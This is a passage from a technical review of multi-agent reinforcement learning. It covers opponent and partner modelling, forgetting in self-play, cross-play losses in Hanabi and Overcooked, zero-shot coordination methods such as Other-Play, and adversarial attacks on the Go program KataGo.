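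*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) covers the missing case, but with different opponents: 43 programs from competitions held in the early 2000s. Some always throw rock or follow a fixed sequence, while others use sophisticated methods to predict their opponent. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and an agent's score is its average total against a program picked at random.

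Lanctot and colleagues trained two recurrent agents against each other for 600,000 matches. Even with the best settings, the agents scored only about 16. The same kind of agent scored 220 after training for 200,000 matches against the 43 programs. Some of that score could come from having trained against the same opponents it was tested on, so they also trained agents on 33 programs and tested them on the other ten. The average score over 50 such splits was between 120 and 130.

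This supports the 2019 claim better than Zhou and colleagues' own experiment does, because the co-trained agents had memory and still adapted poorly. They seem to have learned to play almost at random. Their worst average loss to any program was 9.3 points, about the same as the 9.31 measured for a player that makes each throw a third of the time. When both players are close to random, neither can gain much by studying the other's history, so neither has much reason to learn to do so.

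But the result also counts against the claim that an explicit model is necessary. The agents that scored 120 to 130 against unfamiliar programs had no component for predicting their opponent. They used the same kind of network as the co-trained agents but faced a wider range of opponents.

### MADDPG trains with opponent models and deploys without them

Zhou and colleagues' main example of co-learning is MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* as a method for cooperative, competitive and mixed games. Each agent $i$ has an actor and a critic, and the critic also takes in the other agents' actions:

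$$\text{actor: } a_i = \mu_i(o_i), \qquad \text{critic: } Q_i(x, a_1, \ldots, a_n).$$

Here $o_i$ is agent $i$'s own observation, while $x$ can contain all agents' observations. Giving the critic the other agents' actions makes training steadier, because when the same move stops winning, the critic's estimate can reflect what the opponents did differently.

The critic is not an opponent model in itself. It estimates how good a combination of actions would be, without predicting which combination will occur. To train it, however, the algorithm needs such predictions, because the critic's target is

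$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(x', a'_1, \ldots, a'_n),$$

where $x'$ is the next situation and $a'_j$ is what agent $j$ would do in it. By default, MADDPG gets these actions by running the other agents' actual policies. Maisonhaute and colleagues trace this requirement to MADDPG's particular form of critic and point out that another centralised-critic method, COMA, does without it.

If the other agents' policies are unavailable, agent $i$ can use records of past play to train an explicit opponent model, a network $\hat\mu_i^j$ that predicts agent $j$'s action from agent $j$'s observation. On a cooperative communication task, Lowe and colleagues found that agents trained with these predictions succeeded as often as agents trained with the true policies, even though some predictions were quite inaccurate.

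The deployed agent uses none of this, because the predictions go only into the critic's target and the critic has no role after training. The actor couldn't easily use the predictive network, which needs the other agent's observations as input. The actors in these experiments also had no memory, so they couldn't build a new model during play. LOLA, a 2018 method that accounts for the opponent's next learning step, similarly uses its model of the opponent to compute training updates.

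Some co-learning methods build explicit models but leave them out of the agent they deploy, so it is too broad to say that co-learning keeps only an implicit model. Including the explicit models wouldn't be enough, because they describe the agents from training. They would be wrong about an unfamiliar player until something updated them from that player's behaviour.

Lowe and colleagues recognised that agents could overfit to their competitors and fail when those competitors changed strategy. They therefore gave each agent several sub-policies and picked one at random for each episode, so the other agents had to learn responses that worked against all of them. In competitive games, agents trained this way outperformed agents with a single policy. Training with sub-policies makes a policy more robust, but a deployed sub-policy without memory still treats every opponent alike.

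### Forgetting earlier opponents

Each update responds to the current opponent, so nothing in it preserves what the agent learned about earlier ones. In the rock-paper-scissors calculation, further training makes A lose a good response to an earlier version of B. At step 9, B throws paper 53% of the time. A's policy at step 18 would earn 0.12 a round against that version of B, but A's policy at step 37 would lose 0.16 a round to it.

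Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the same forgetting in AlphaStar, an agent that outranked 99.8% of human players. They took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaged this over training. The average was 46% for plain self-play and 69% to 71% for three methods that also trained against past versions. Forgetting barely showed in the agents' Elo ratings, which measure overall playing strength. Plain self-play reached 1,519, and the best of the other methods reached 1,540.

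Training an agent against past versions of itself derives from fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player tracks how often the other has made each move and responds to those frequencies. An opponent that has thrown rock three times and scissors once is treated as 75% likely to throw rock. Fictitious self-play replaces the counts with a pool of saved networks and trains the agent against a uniform mixture of them. Like MADDPG, it keeps a detailed record of other players during training and then deploys the policy without that record.

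How far back the pool should reach depends on the game. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) trained simulated sumo wrestlers against randomly chosen versions of themselves, varying the age of the oldest version allowed, and then had the resulting wrestlers fight each other. Humanoids that trained only against the latest version won 25% of their bouts, compared with 63% for those that sampled from the more recent half of training. Four-legged wrestlers did best when they sampled from the whole of training, winning 50% of their bouts, compared with 34% for those that trained only against the latest version. This is probably because an untrained humanoid falls over at once, so its opponent learns nothing, while an untrained four-legged wrestler is still an obstacle in a small ring.

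*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a compromise used to train OpenAI Five, a large system for a team battle game. The system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. This was meant to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide range of opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its latest predecessor.

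Training against a pool of past versions doesn't guarantee that a policy will adapt to new opponents, because the pool contains only strategies from one training run. In the wrestling project, policies trained for a long time overfitted to their opponent's behaviour and did badly against opponents from runs with a different random seed. Training three policies together, each against current and past versions of the others, made the humanoid wrestlers considerably stronger but made little difference to the four-legged ones. All the wrestlers had recurrent memory, so memory alone had not made the humanoids robust.

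Training against a pool can at best give an agent without memory a good compromise strategy. Vinyals and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games fictitious self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing each move one third of the time. Lanctot and colleagues tested a different method that also aims for equilibrium. Its agent was hard to exploit, but it scored close to zero against the 43 programs because it didn't take advantage of their weaknesses.

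If training picks one past version from a pool as the opponent for a whole episode, an agent with memory can gain by working out which version it is facing and adapting to it. However, it learns to recognise only the versions in the pool.

### Co-learning in 2025 and 2026

MADDPG has largely gone out of use. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, but many kept the centralised critic. In November 2026, Maisonhaute and colleagues still described a centralised critic with separate actors as the most common form of centralised training. Agents trained this way are still deployed without their critic.

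Forgetting is still a known problem in self-play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that agents may cycle through strategies and lose the ability to beat earlier versions of themselves. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both this problem and overfitting to a single opponent. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton player that trained mostly against recent versions of itself stopped improving after about three million steps, possibly because it had adapted to a narrow style of play. The developers then brought back older versions as opponents for the next three million steps.

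The remedies have changed little since AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, agents play 80% of their games against their current policy and the rest against stored versions, favouring those that beat them. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a system for a card game with hidden hands, saves a copy of its agent every 10,000 games and keeps every copy. It usually favours opponents that the agent beats about half the time, and it also mixes in opponents from outside the training run, including a rule-based player. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) picks one past version at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end, which would let an agent with memory work out which opponent it is facing.

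Training against past versions doesn't always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in a card game, agents that trained only against their current selves did better on all three tests than agents that trained against past versions. The gap was 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 3.7 to 6.1 with another. The paper suggests that games against old versions use training time on mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit. However, these tests measured playing strength, and AlphaStar's ratings showed that an agent can be strong and still forget how to beat earlier opponents.

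Gradient training still stores what it learns in weights that normally stay fixed during play. The main change is how much history a policy can use. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) calls agents "naive" if they consider only the current episode. The paper's own agents use a history that spans many episodes and contains traces of how the other players are learning. Such an agent can revise its response to another player without changing its weights, provided its training included players whose changes were worth tracking.

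## How much is lost when the other players are replaced?

Researchers can measure how much an agent depends on its training partners by training several groups of agents separately under the same conditions, then having members of different groups play together. In some tasks the score barely changes, while in others the agents lose almost all of it.

### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave this test a standard form. They ran the same two-player experiment several times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the other chance events in training. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then filled in a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the two players' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes,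 when player 1 from run $i$ meets player 2 from run $j$. Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal, and pairs of strangers fill the rest. If $\bar{D}$ is the mean of the diagonal entries and $\bar{O}$ the mean of the others, the proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

They named the effect joint-policy correlation and measured it for independent learners in three grid-world tasks, where each agent sees only the area around it. In laser tag, an agent scores a point and sends its opponent back to a starting position by hitting it twice with a beam. In gathering, agents collect apples that grow back. In pathfinding, both agents score when both have reached their destinations. The last three columns of the table show the results after a remedy described below.

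| Task | Together | Apart | Loss | Together, remedy | Apart, remedy | Loss, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

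(The losses are the published ones. For small3, the published averages actually give 60.7% and 13.1%.)

The laser-tag losses grow with the size of the map, as more of it lies out of view. Performance barely drops in gathering and pathfinding, presumably because they require no coordination. An agent can collect apples or walk to its destination in much the same way whoever the other player is.

In laser tag, players lose no points when they are hit, so a lower combined score means only that the two players hit each other less often. Strangers may be worse at hunting each other or harder to hit, and the matrix doesn't show which.

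The remedy is to train each player against a mixture of policies. Each player keeps a list of policies, starting with one that moves at random. Each round, a player trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' lists and adds it to its own. The algorithm then simulates games between the listed policies, records the average rewards in a table, and uses the table to set how often each policy is drawn in the next round. Independent learning, which always draws the opponent's current policy, and fictitious play are special cases of this method. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy a minimum probability so that none dropped out. For the grid worlds, they used a faster version that trains ten levels of policies in parallel. On the largest map, five levels did nearly as well as ten, with a loss of 15.6%, while three levels left a loss of 24.6%.

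After this training, which prepared them for many kinds of player, strangers scored more than two and a half times as much on small3 and small4. In pathfinding and gathering, where the other player hardly mattered, they scored 14% and 6% less than before.

### Three causes of a loss

Agents may do badly with new partners because they have learned incompatible conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Players who train together settle on one of the nine and earn the maximum of 1 every time. Players from separate training runs may have settled on different levers. If all nine are equally likely, they match one time in nine and average 0.11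 points.

An agent may also fail because a new partner leads it into situations it never met in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, isolate this cause with the Button Game, in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. The bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses, so Bob could guess the animal correctly with any Alice. Pairs that trained together still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned about only the bulbs that its own Alice tended to light. A Bob that trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice, without needing to agree on anything with its partner or find out anything about it.

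The remaining cause is a failure to infer how the partner behaves. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-round game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, for 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, or pass for 0. Bob then learns the true number. Suppose each Alice has a fixed code with a different signal for each number, and all such codes are equally likely. Without memory, Bob would lose points on average by guessing, so it should always pass and score 0. If Bob knows the code, it scores 16. If Bob remembers which number went with each signal, it can pass the first time it sees each of three signals, work out the fourth by elimination, and score about 13.

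Ni and colleagues compared a single Bob trained with a whole pool of Alices, a method that infers the partner's intentions and picks a matching specialist, and an "oracle" Bob that had trained with the same Alice it was tested with. With a small pool, the single policy and the inference method did about equally well. As the pool grew, the single policy settled into a compromise, while the inference method kept adapting. The oracle's score is useful for diagnosis because it shows how well an agent could do if it already knew the code.

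These causes overlap. Incompatible codes do harm only until one player learns the other's, which takes three rounds in the signalling game. In the lever game, the players meet only once and can't learn, so the only solution is to avoid making an arbitrary choice beforehand.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each colour in order, and they have a limited supply of hints about the colours and ranks in each other's hands. Players can give a hint a private meaning. One agent that Hu and colleagues examined hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its worst partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

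Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, prevents many such codes without bringing in new partners. At the start of each training episode, each agent receives its own random shuffle of the colours, so a card that looks red to one may look blue to the other. The rules treat all colours alike, so the game itself is unchanged, but a code based on one particular colour no longer works. The agent maximises

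$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy under that relabelling, and $J$ is the expected return. In the lever game, relabelling makes the nine best levers interchangeable, so an Other-Play agent pulls the lever that pays 0.9 and always finds its partner there.

They trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds. The baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method for Hanabi at the time. Some versions also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether the agent's own cards were ready to play or discard. The last two rows come from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025).

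| Training method, two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Policy gradient, low entropy bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Policy gradient, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

Plain SAD loses 89% of its score with unfamiliar partners. Other-Play and the auxiliary task together cut the loss to 8%, though neither predicts anything about the partner. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what they could establish about the cards.

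Forkel and colleagues almost eliminated the loss by changing one setting of a standard algorithm, the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random during training. When the bonus is large enough, agents gain nothing from a private code because their partners act too unpredictably to follow it. Separate runs then tend towards the same policy, which treats equivalent options alike. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action. Forkel and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point, for policies stored as tables and updated in infinitely small steps along the exact gradient.

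The loss was even larger with more players. With the low bonus, five-player teams scored 24.09 among themselves and 0.32 with unfamiliar partners. With a higher bonus and a different network design, they scored 23.73 and 23.59 respectively.

Another guessing game shows a drawback of the method. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can send Bob one of two free signals, give up points to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1 point. Bob then earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. If showing the animal takes 8 points, the best policy without a private code is to show it, for a net 2 points. But when the bonus is large enough to prevent private codes, Bob acts too randomly to be reliable even after seeing the animal, so Alice learns to quit. Something similar seems to happen in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the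 agents could no longer learn to play well. Other-Play agents coordinate to some extent in Yokai, and Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that they do so equally well whether they differ in both training code and seed or in seed alone.

Human partners are a harder test than other agents. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The average score was 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. With the same deck of cards, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained by the same method from other seeds, so coordinating well with similar agents did not guarantee coordinating well with people. The shortfall can't be attributed entirely to the agents, because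 the players knew the game but were not experts.

### Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks in a small grid kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents in five kitchens by self-play and by population-based training, in which agents play with other members of an evolving group. They then paired the agents with a "proxy human", a network trained to imitate recorded human play, and with 60 real people.

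The self-play agents did very well with each other and much worse with either kind of new partner. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they waited for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Part of any such drop occurs because people move more slowly than trained agents, not because of poor coordination. Under a formula like $R_-$, which compares the new pair with the old one, this part would still count against the agent. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy human. It scored less with the proxy than two self-play agents do together, but far more than a self-play agent does with the proxy. The gap between the two scores with the proxy is the part of the drop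 that a better agent could have avoided.

They also trained an agent with a different imitation of human play as its partner. With real people, this agent beat both self-play and population-based training in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The human model served only as a training partner, and the deployed agent didn't consult or update it, so this result doesn't show that modelling a partner during play helps. The researchers also put a human model inside a planning program, which did well if the model was an exact copy of its partner. With an imperfect model, the program got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

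Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation. The imitation model behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may simply have exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, since population-based agents should also be more robust and still did badly. Gessler and colleagues later tested the idea more directly. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play. Another ten also trained only with themselves, but their training episodes began from positions saved from games between different agents in the group.

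| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

The varied starts nearly eliminated the loss in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can complete a dish alone. The loss fell from 64% to 24% in Counter Circuit and from 55% to 26% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations explains most of the failures in Overcooked. The evidence for this is very strong in Forced Coordination but weaker in the other two kitchens, where about a quarter of the score was still lost. The saved positions also reflected the other agents' habits, such as where they left their onions,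 so the agents may have learned a little about one another's conventions from these positions.

Conventions also seem to matter with human partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. The convention from plain self-play worked well in about half of the situations where different conventions called for different moves, while the rest required other conventions.

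Gessler and colleagues built a harder version, OvercookedV2, in which cooks see only part of the kitchen and may not know the recipe. Varied starts are no longer enough in this version. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested agents on one of its layouts. A standard algorithm scored 167.6 in self-play and 104.2 in cross-play, while Other-Play scored 116.8 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues had reported only 47 for Other-Play, and Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to centring each input image on the agent, which prevented conventions tied to fixed places in the kitchen. Designers who use Other-Play have to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and some are easy to miss.

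Researchers still use the original game for tests with people. In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reported on 73 people who each played with six kinds of agent in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. Agents trained with varied partners and varied kitchens coordinated better than the others.

### Go

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play agents had done well against human experts because the games were competitive. In their zero-sum example, an agent that plans for the opponent's best reply expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the shared-reward version, the agent expects to earn 8 points with a good partner but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

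This protection depends on the agent having found a sound strategy for every position the opponent can reach. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo, a leading self-play Go program, lacked such a strategy. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. Even amateurs could beat the adversary. Its most effective trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround KataGo's ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

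In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the attack, training it through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same encirclement.

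The Go result shows that KataGo was exploitable, but unlike a cross-play matrix, it gives little evidence of how the program performs against an average opponent. The adversary came from a long search for a weakness in one fixed program, and a randomly chosen opponent would be very unlikely to play like that. It is also unclear whether an opponent model would have helped. Both players see the whole board, and a sound defence works no matter who is attacking. KataGo misevaluated the position, so it could have predicted the adversary's next move correctly and still evaluated it as harmless.

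### Self-play drivers that cope with strangers

Some self-play agents do not depend on their training partners. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore by self-play on a map of that city. Every moving car ran the same network. The reward favoured reaching a destination and penalised collisions and leaving the road, while an extra term kept the policy close to the original imitation policy.

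The training was repeated with five seeds, and a car from one run was placed among cars from another. Across 19 saved versions of the policy, the success rate with cars from a different run ranged from 87.2% to 94.3%. It never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points from the rate with cars from the same run. Transfers from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh gave similar results.

Wang and colleagues credit the human driving data. All five runs began with the same habits and had to stay close to them, which left little room to develop different ones. This is plausible, but the cross-play test covered only policies that had started this way. A policy trained from scratch reached its destinations even more often in self-play, and its cross-play score would have provided the missing comparison.

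The task may also limit how much performance can drop when the other drivers are replaced. The policy failed in 7.7% of the Singapore episodes, mostly because cars ran out of time. Only 0.7% of episodes involved a collision with another vehicle. If most trips depend on staying in lane and following the road, the task resembles gathering more than Hanabi.

The policy did reach its destination less often when the surrounding cars were replaced with ones that replayed the recorded movements of human drivers, though still much more often than before its adaptation. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to merge in ways that relied on others to make room. But some of the failures may come from the recording, because a replayed car can't brake for another car where a real driver would have reacted.

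### Telling the causes apart

A cross-play matrix shows the size of a loss but not its cause. Swapping a self-play partner for a person changes the conventions, the situations the agent faces and the partner's skill at once. To identify a cause, an experiment has to change one of these and keep the others as constant as possible.

| Possible cause | Informative change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible conventions | Relabel equivalent options during training, with no new partners | SAD's Hanabi cross-play score rises from 2.52 to 15.32 |
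| Unfamiliar situations | Start training from more positions, with the same partner | The gap in Forced Coordination almost closes |
| Failure to infer the partner | Compare with an agent that already knows the partner's policy | The oracle in the signalling game |

The effect of such a change can still have more than one explanation. The entropy bonus in Hanabi discourages private codes, but it also makes play more random, which takes agents into more situations during training.

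In Benintendi and colleagues' Card Alignment Game, two agents must choose the same card out of five after seven steps of deliberation. Agents trained by ordinary self-play always succeeded with their training partners, but matched strangers only 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Other-Play stopped agents from relying on arbitrary conventions, such as favouring a colour or position, and even pairs that had trained together fell to 20% because they had nothing left to coordinate on. The researchers then let each agent see where its partner's network was attending, and trained the agents to attend to the same objects. Strangers then chose the same card 82% of the time. When the researchers removed the view of the partner's attention but kept the rest of the training, the agents did no better than with Other-Play alone.

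So these agents needed information about their partner during the episode, and they got it through a channel the designers had added, which an outside partner might not provide. The game also shows that an opponent model can't help without evidence, since the agents had no other way to observe each other before choosing.

As evidence for Zhou and colleagues' argument, the losses in laser tag, Hanabi and Overcooked confirm that co-trained agents can be badly prepared for players they don't know, but not that an opponent model would have prevented the losses. In two-player Hanabi, a larger entropy bonus nearly eliminated the loss, and in Forced Coordination a wider choice of starting positions did almost as much.

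## Can memory and varied training replace an explicit model?

An agent with memory that trains with enough different partners might learn to adapt without producing a readable prediction about any of them. Zhou and colleagues' recurrent network did this in rock-paper-scissors, and Lanctot and colleagues' agents did it against programs they had not trained with. (Zhou and colleagues call such a network explicit, but its model is implicit because the network outputs no readable prediction.) But rock-paper-scissors is a small zero-sum game in which the agent can see the opponent's moves. In a cooperative task, the agent may have to infer something less visible, such as how good its partner is at a job.

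### How a network adapts with fixed weights

A recurrent network applies the same function at every step:

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the latest observation, $m_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous step, and $\pi_t$ is the output, either a prediction or a set of action probabilities. The weights of $f$ stay fixed after training and only the memory changes, as with the tally in rock-paper-scissors.

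Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how training can turn $f$ into a learning rule. Suppose the task is to predict the tosses of a biased coin. For each training episode, the designer draws a new coin, clears the network's memory and scores its prediction of every toss, but never reveals the bias. The network can improve its score only by using the earlier tosses. If all biases are equally likely, the best possible prediction after $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads is

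$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{n_H + 1}{n + 2}.$$

After a single head, for example, the predicted probability of heads is 2/3. Heads then tails and tails then heads both give 1/2, so a good memory can represent the two sequences in the same way. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed nearly the same grid as the counts of heads and tails, although the network had not been explicitly trained to count.

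In theory, a network that fully optimises this kind of objective behaves as if it were updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact solution.

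The same reasoning applies to partners. In the matching game, half the partners play left 90% of the time and the other half play right 90% of the time. If a partner's first move is left, the partner is left-leaning with probability 0.9 and will play left next with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A recurrent agent trained with these partners for reward alone could learn to copy whichever side its partner has chosen more often, without an explicit output for the partner's type.

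Ortega and colleagues' argument assumes that the network faces a process it trained on. The agent in the matching game adapts only among the kinds of partner its training prepared it for. If it meets a partner outside that range, such as one that strictly alternates starting with left, it does poorly. On every even round, the agent has seen one more left than right, so it plays left and misses. On every odd round, the counts are tied and it guesses. It averages 0.25, half of what it would earn by always playing left.

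### Cooks with different speeds

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in Overcooked. The work was split into two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner had a cooldown for each subtask, the number of time steps it had to wait between actions, so one partner might be quick at preparing and slow at serving. The main agent had a cooldown of 2 for everything and could use an extra action to tell the partner which subtask to work on.

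This agent was an ordinary gated recurrent unit. It was rewarded only for delivering soup, apart from small rewards for intermediate steps in the first third of training. It had no component designed to predict its partner and received no reward for doing so. It trained with cooldowns drawn from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and was tested with cooldowns drawn from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10.

They compared it with three other agents, each of which lacked something:

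| Agent | Memory | Varied partners | Can direct the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feedforward network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single-partner network | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-influential network | Yes | Yes | No |

Across five small kitchens, the main agent delivered more soup than either the feedforward or the single-partner network. It also allocated work better. The faster a partner was at one subtask relative to the other, the more time the partner spent on that subtask, and this relationship was stronger with the main agent than with the other two networks.

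To see what the recurrent agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues ran each of them with 46 partners, 20 times per kitchen. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict a partner's speed at one subtask from the agent's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose during play. Accuracy was highest for the main agent. It was lower for the non-influential agent than for any other, including the single-partner agent, even though the non-influential agent had trained with the full range of partners.

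That last result is odd if probe accuracy measures a learned partner model, because training with a single partner doesn't reward an agent for telling partners apart. Any memory of recent events in the kitchen probably contains some trace of how fast the partner works. Mikulik and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they found that they could often match an untrained network's memory to the exact solution's about as closely as a trained network's. So a probe shows that information is present but not that the agent uses it. The evidence from task allocation matters more here because it concerns what the agent did.

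In a second experiment, the partner changed partway through a 600-step episode. Half the training episodes included such a change, at a random point in the middle part, which prepared the agent for the test. In the test, the change always came at step 300, from a partner that prepared ingredients quickly and served slowly to one that did the opposite. In all three kitchens tested, the rate of soup delivery climbed, fell at the switch and then climbed again. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to prepare ingredients and the second to serve. Its memory states also moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner to the region typical of the second.

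In the third experiment, the agent could not see the kitchen or its partner. It could sense only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Partners now always prepared ingredients, and they differed in how often they acted at random. Of the six test partners, three acted randomly at most 10% of the time and three at least 90%. The blind agent trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. An average over good and bad partners can't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to each one, since a policy that worked reasonably well with all of them without adapting would also raise the average.

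### Why influence matters

The non-influential agent had both memory and varied partners, yet its memory held the least information about them. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models form when the agent can use them to decide who does what. This fits the idea that information is valuable when it can change a decision. An agent that controls the division of labour benefits from knowing its partner's strengths, because the best assignment for a partner that is quick at serving is the worst one for a partner that is quick at preparing. Without that control, the agent may do best to work in much the same way with every partner.

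The agent's own speed had a similar effect. When the researchers gave it a cooldown shorter than 2, it learned a policy that didn't depend on the partner, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. When they made it slower, it struggled to learn the task at all.

Probe accuracy may also have been low partly because the non-influential agent had seen less of its partner, and so had less information in memory. An agent that can direct its partner can try it on both subtasks and watch the results. The non-influential agent could not choose what it saw, and its partner changed subtask only once, halfway through. Testing an agent that could watch its partner do both subtasks throughout, but not direct it, would separate the two explanations.

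The agent needs a choice whose best answer depends on the partner. Control over task allocation is one way to create such a choice, but influence in this sense is also not strictly necessary. In the blind experiment, the partner had only one job, so the agent had nothing to assign, but it still made sense for the agent to do more of the preparation when the partner was hopeless. In the matching game, the agent can't tell its partner where to go, but knowing the partner's habit is still worth 0.4 a round. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, report a related result from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where agents had no need to infer who they were playing if training lacked varied opponents or if the designer told them who the opponent was.

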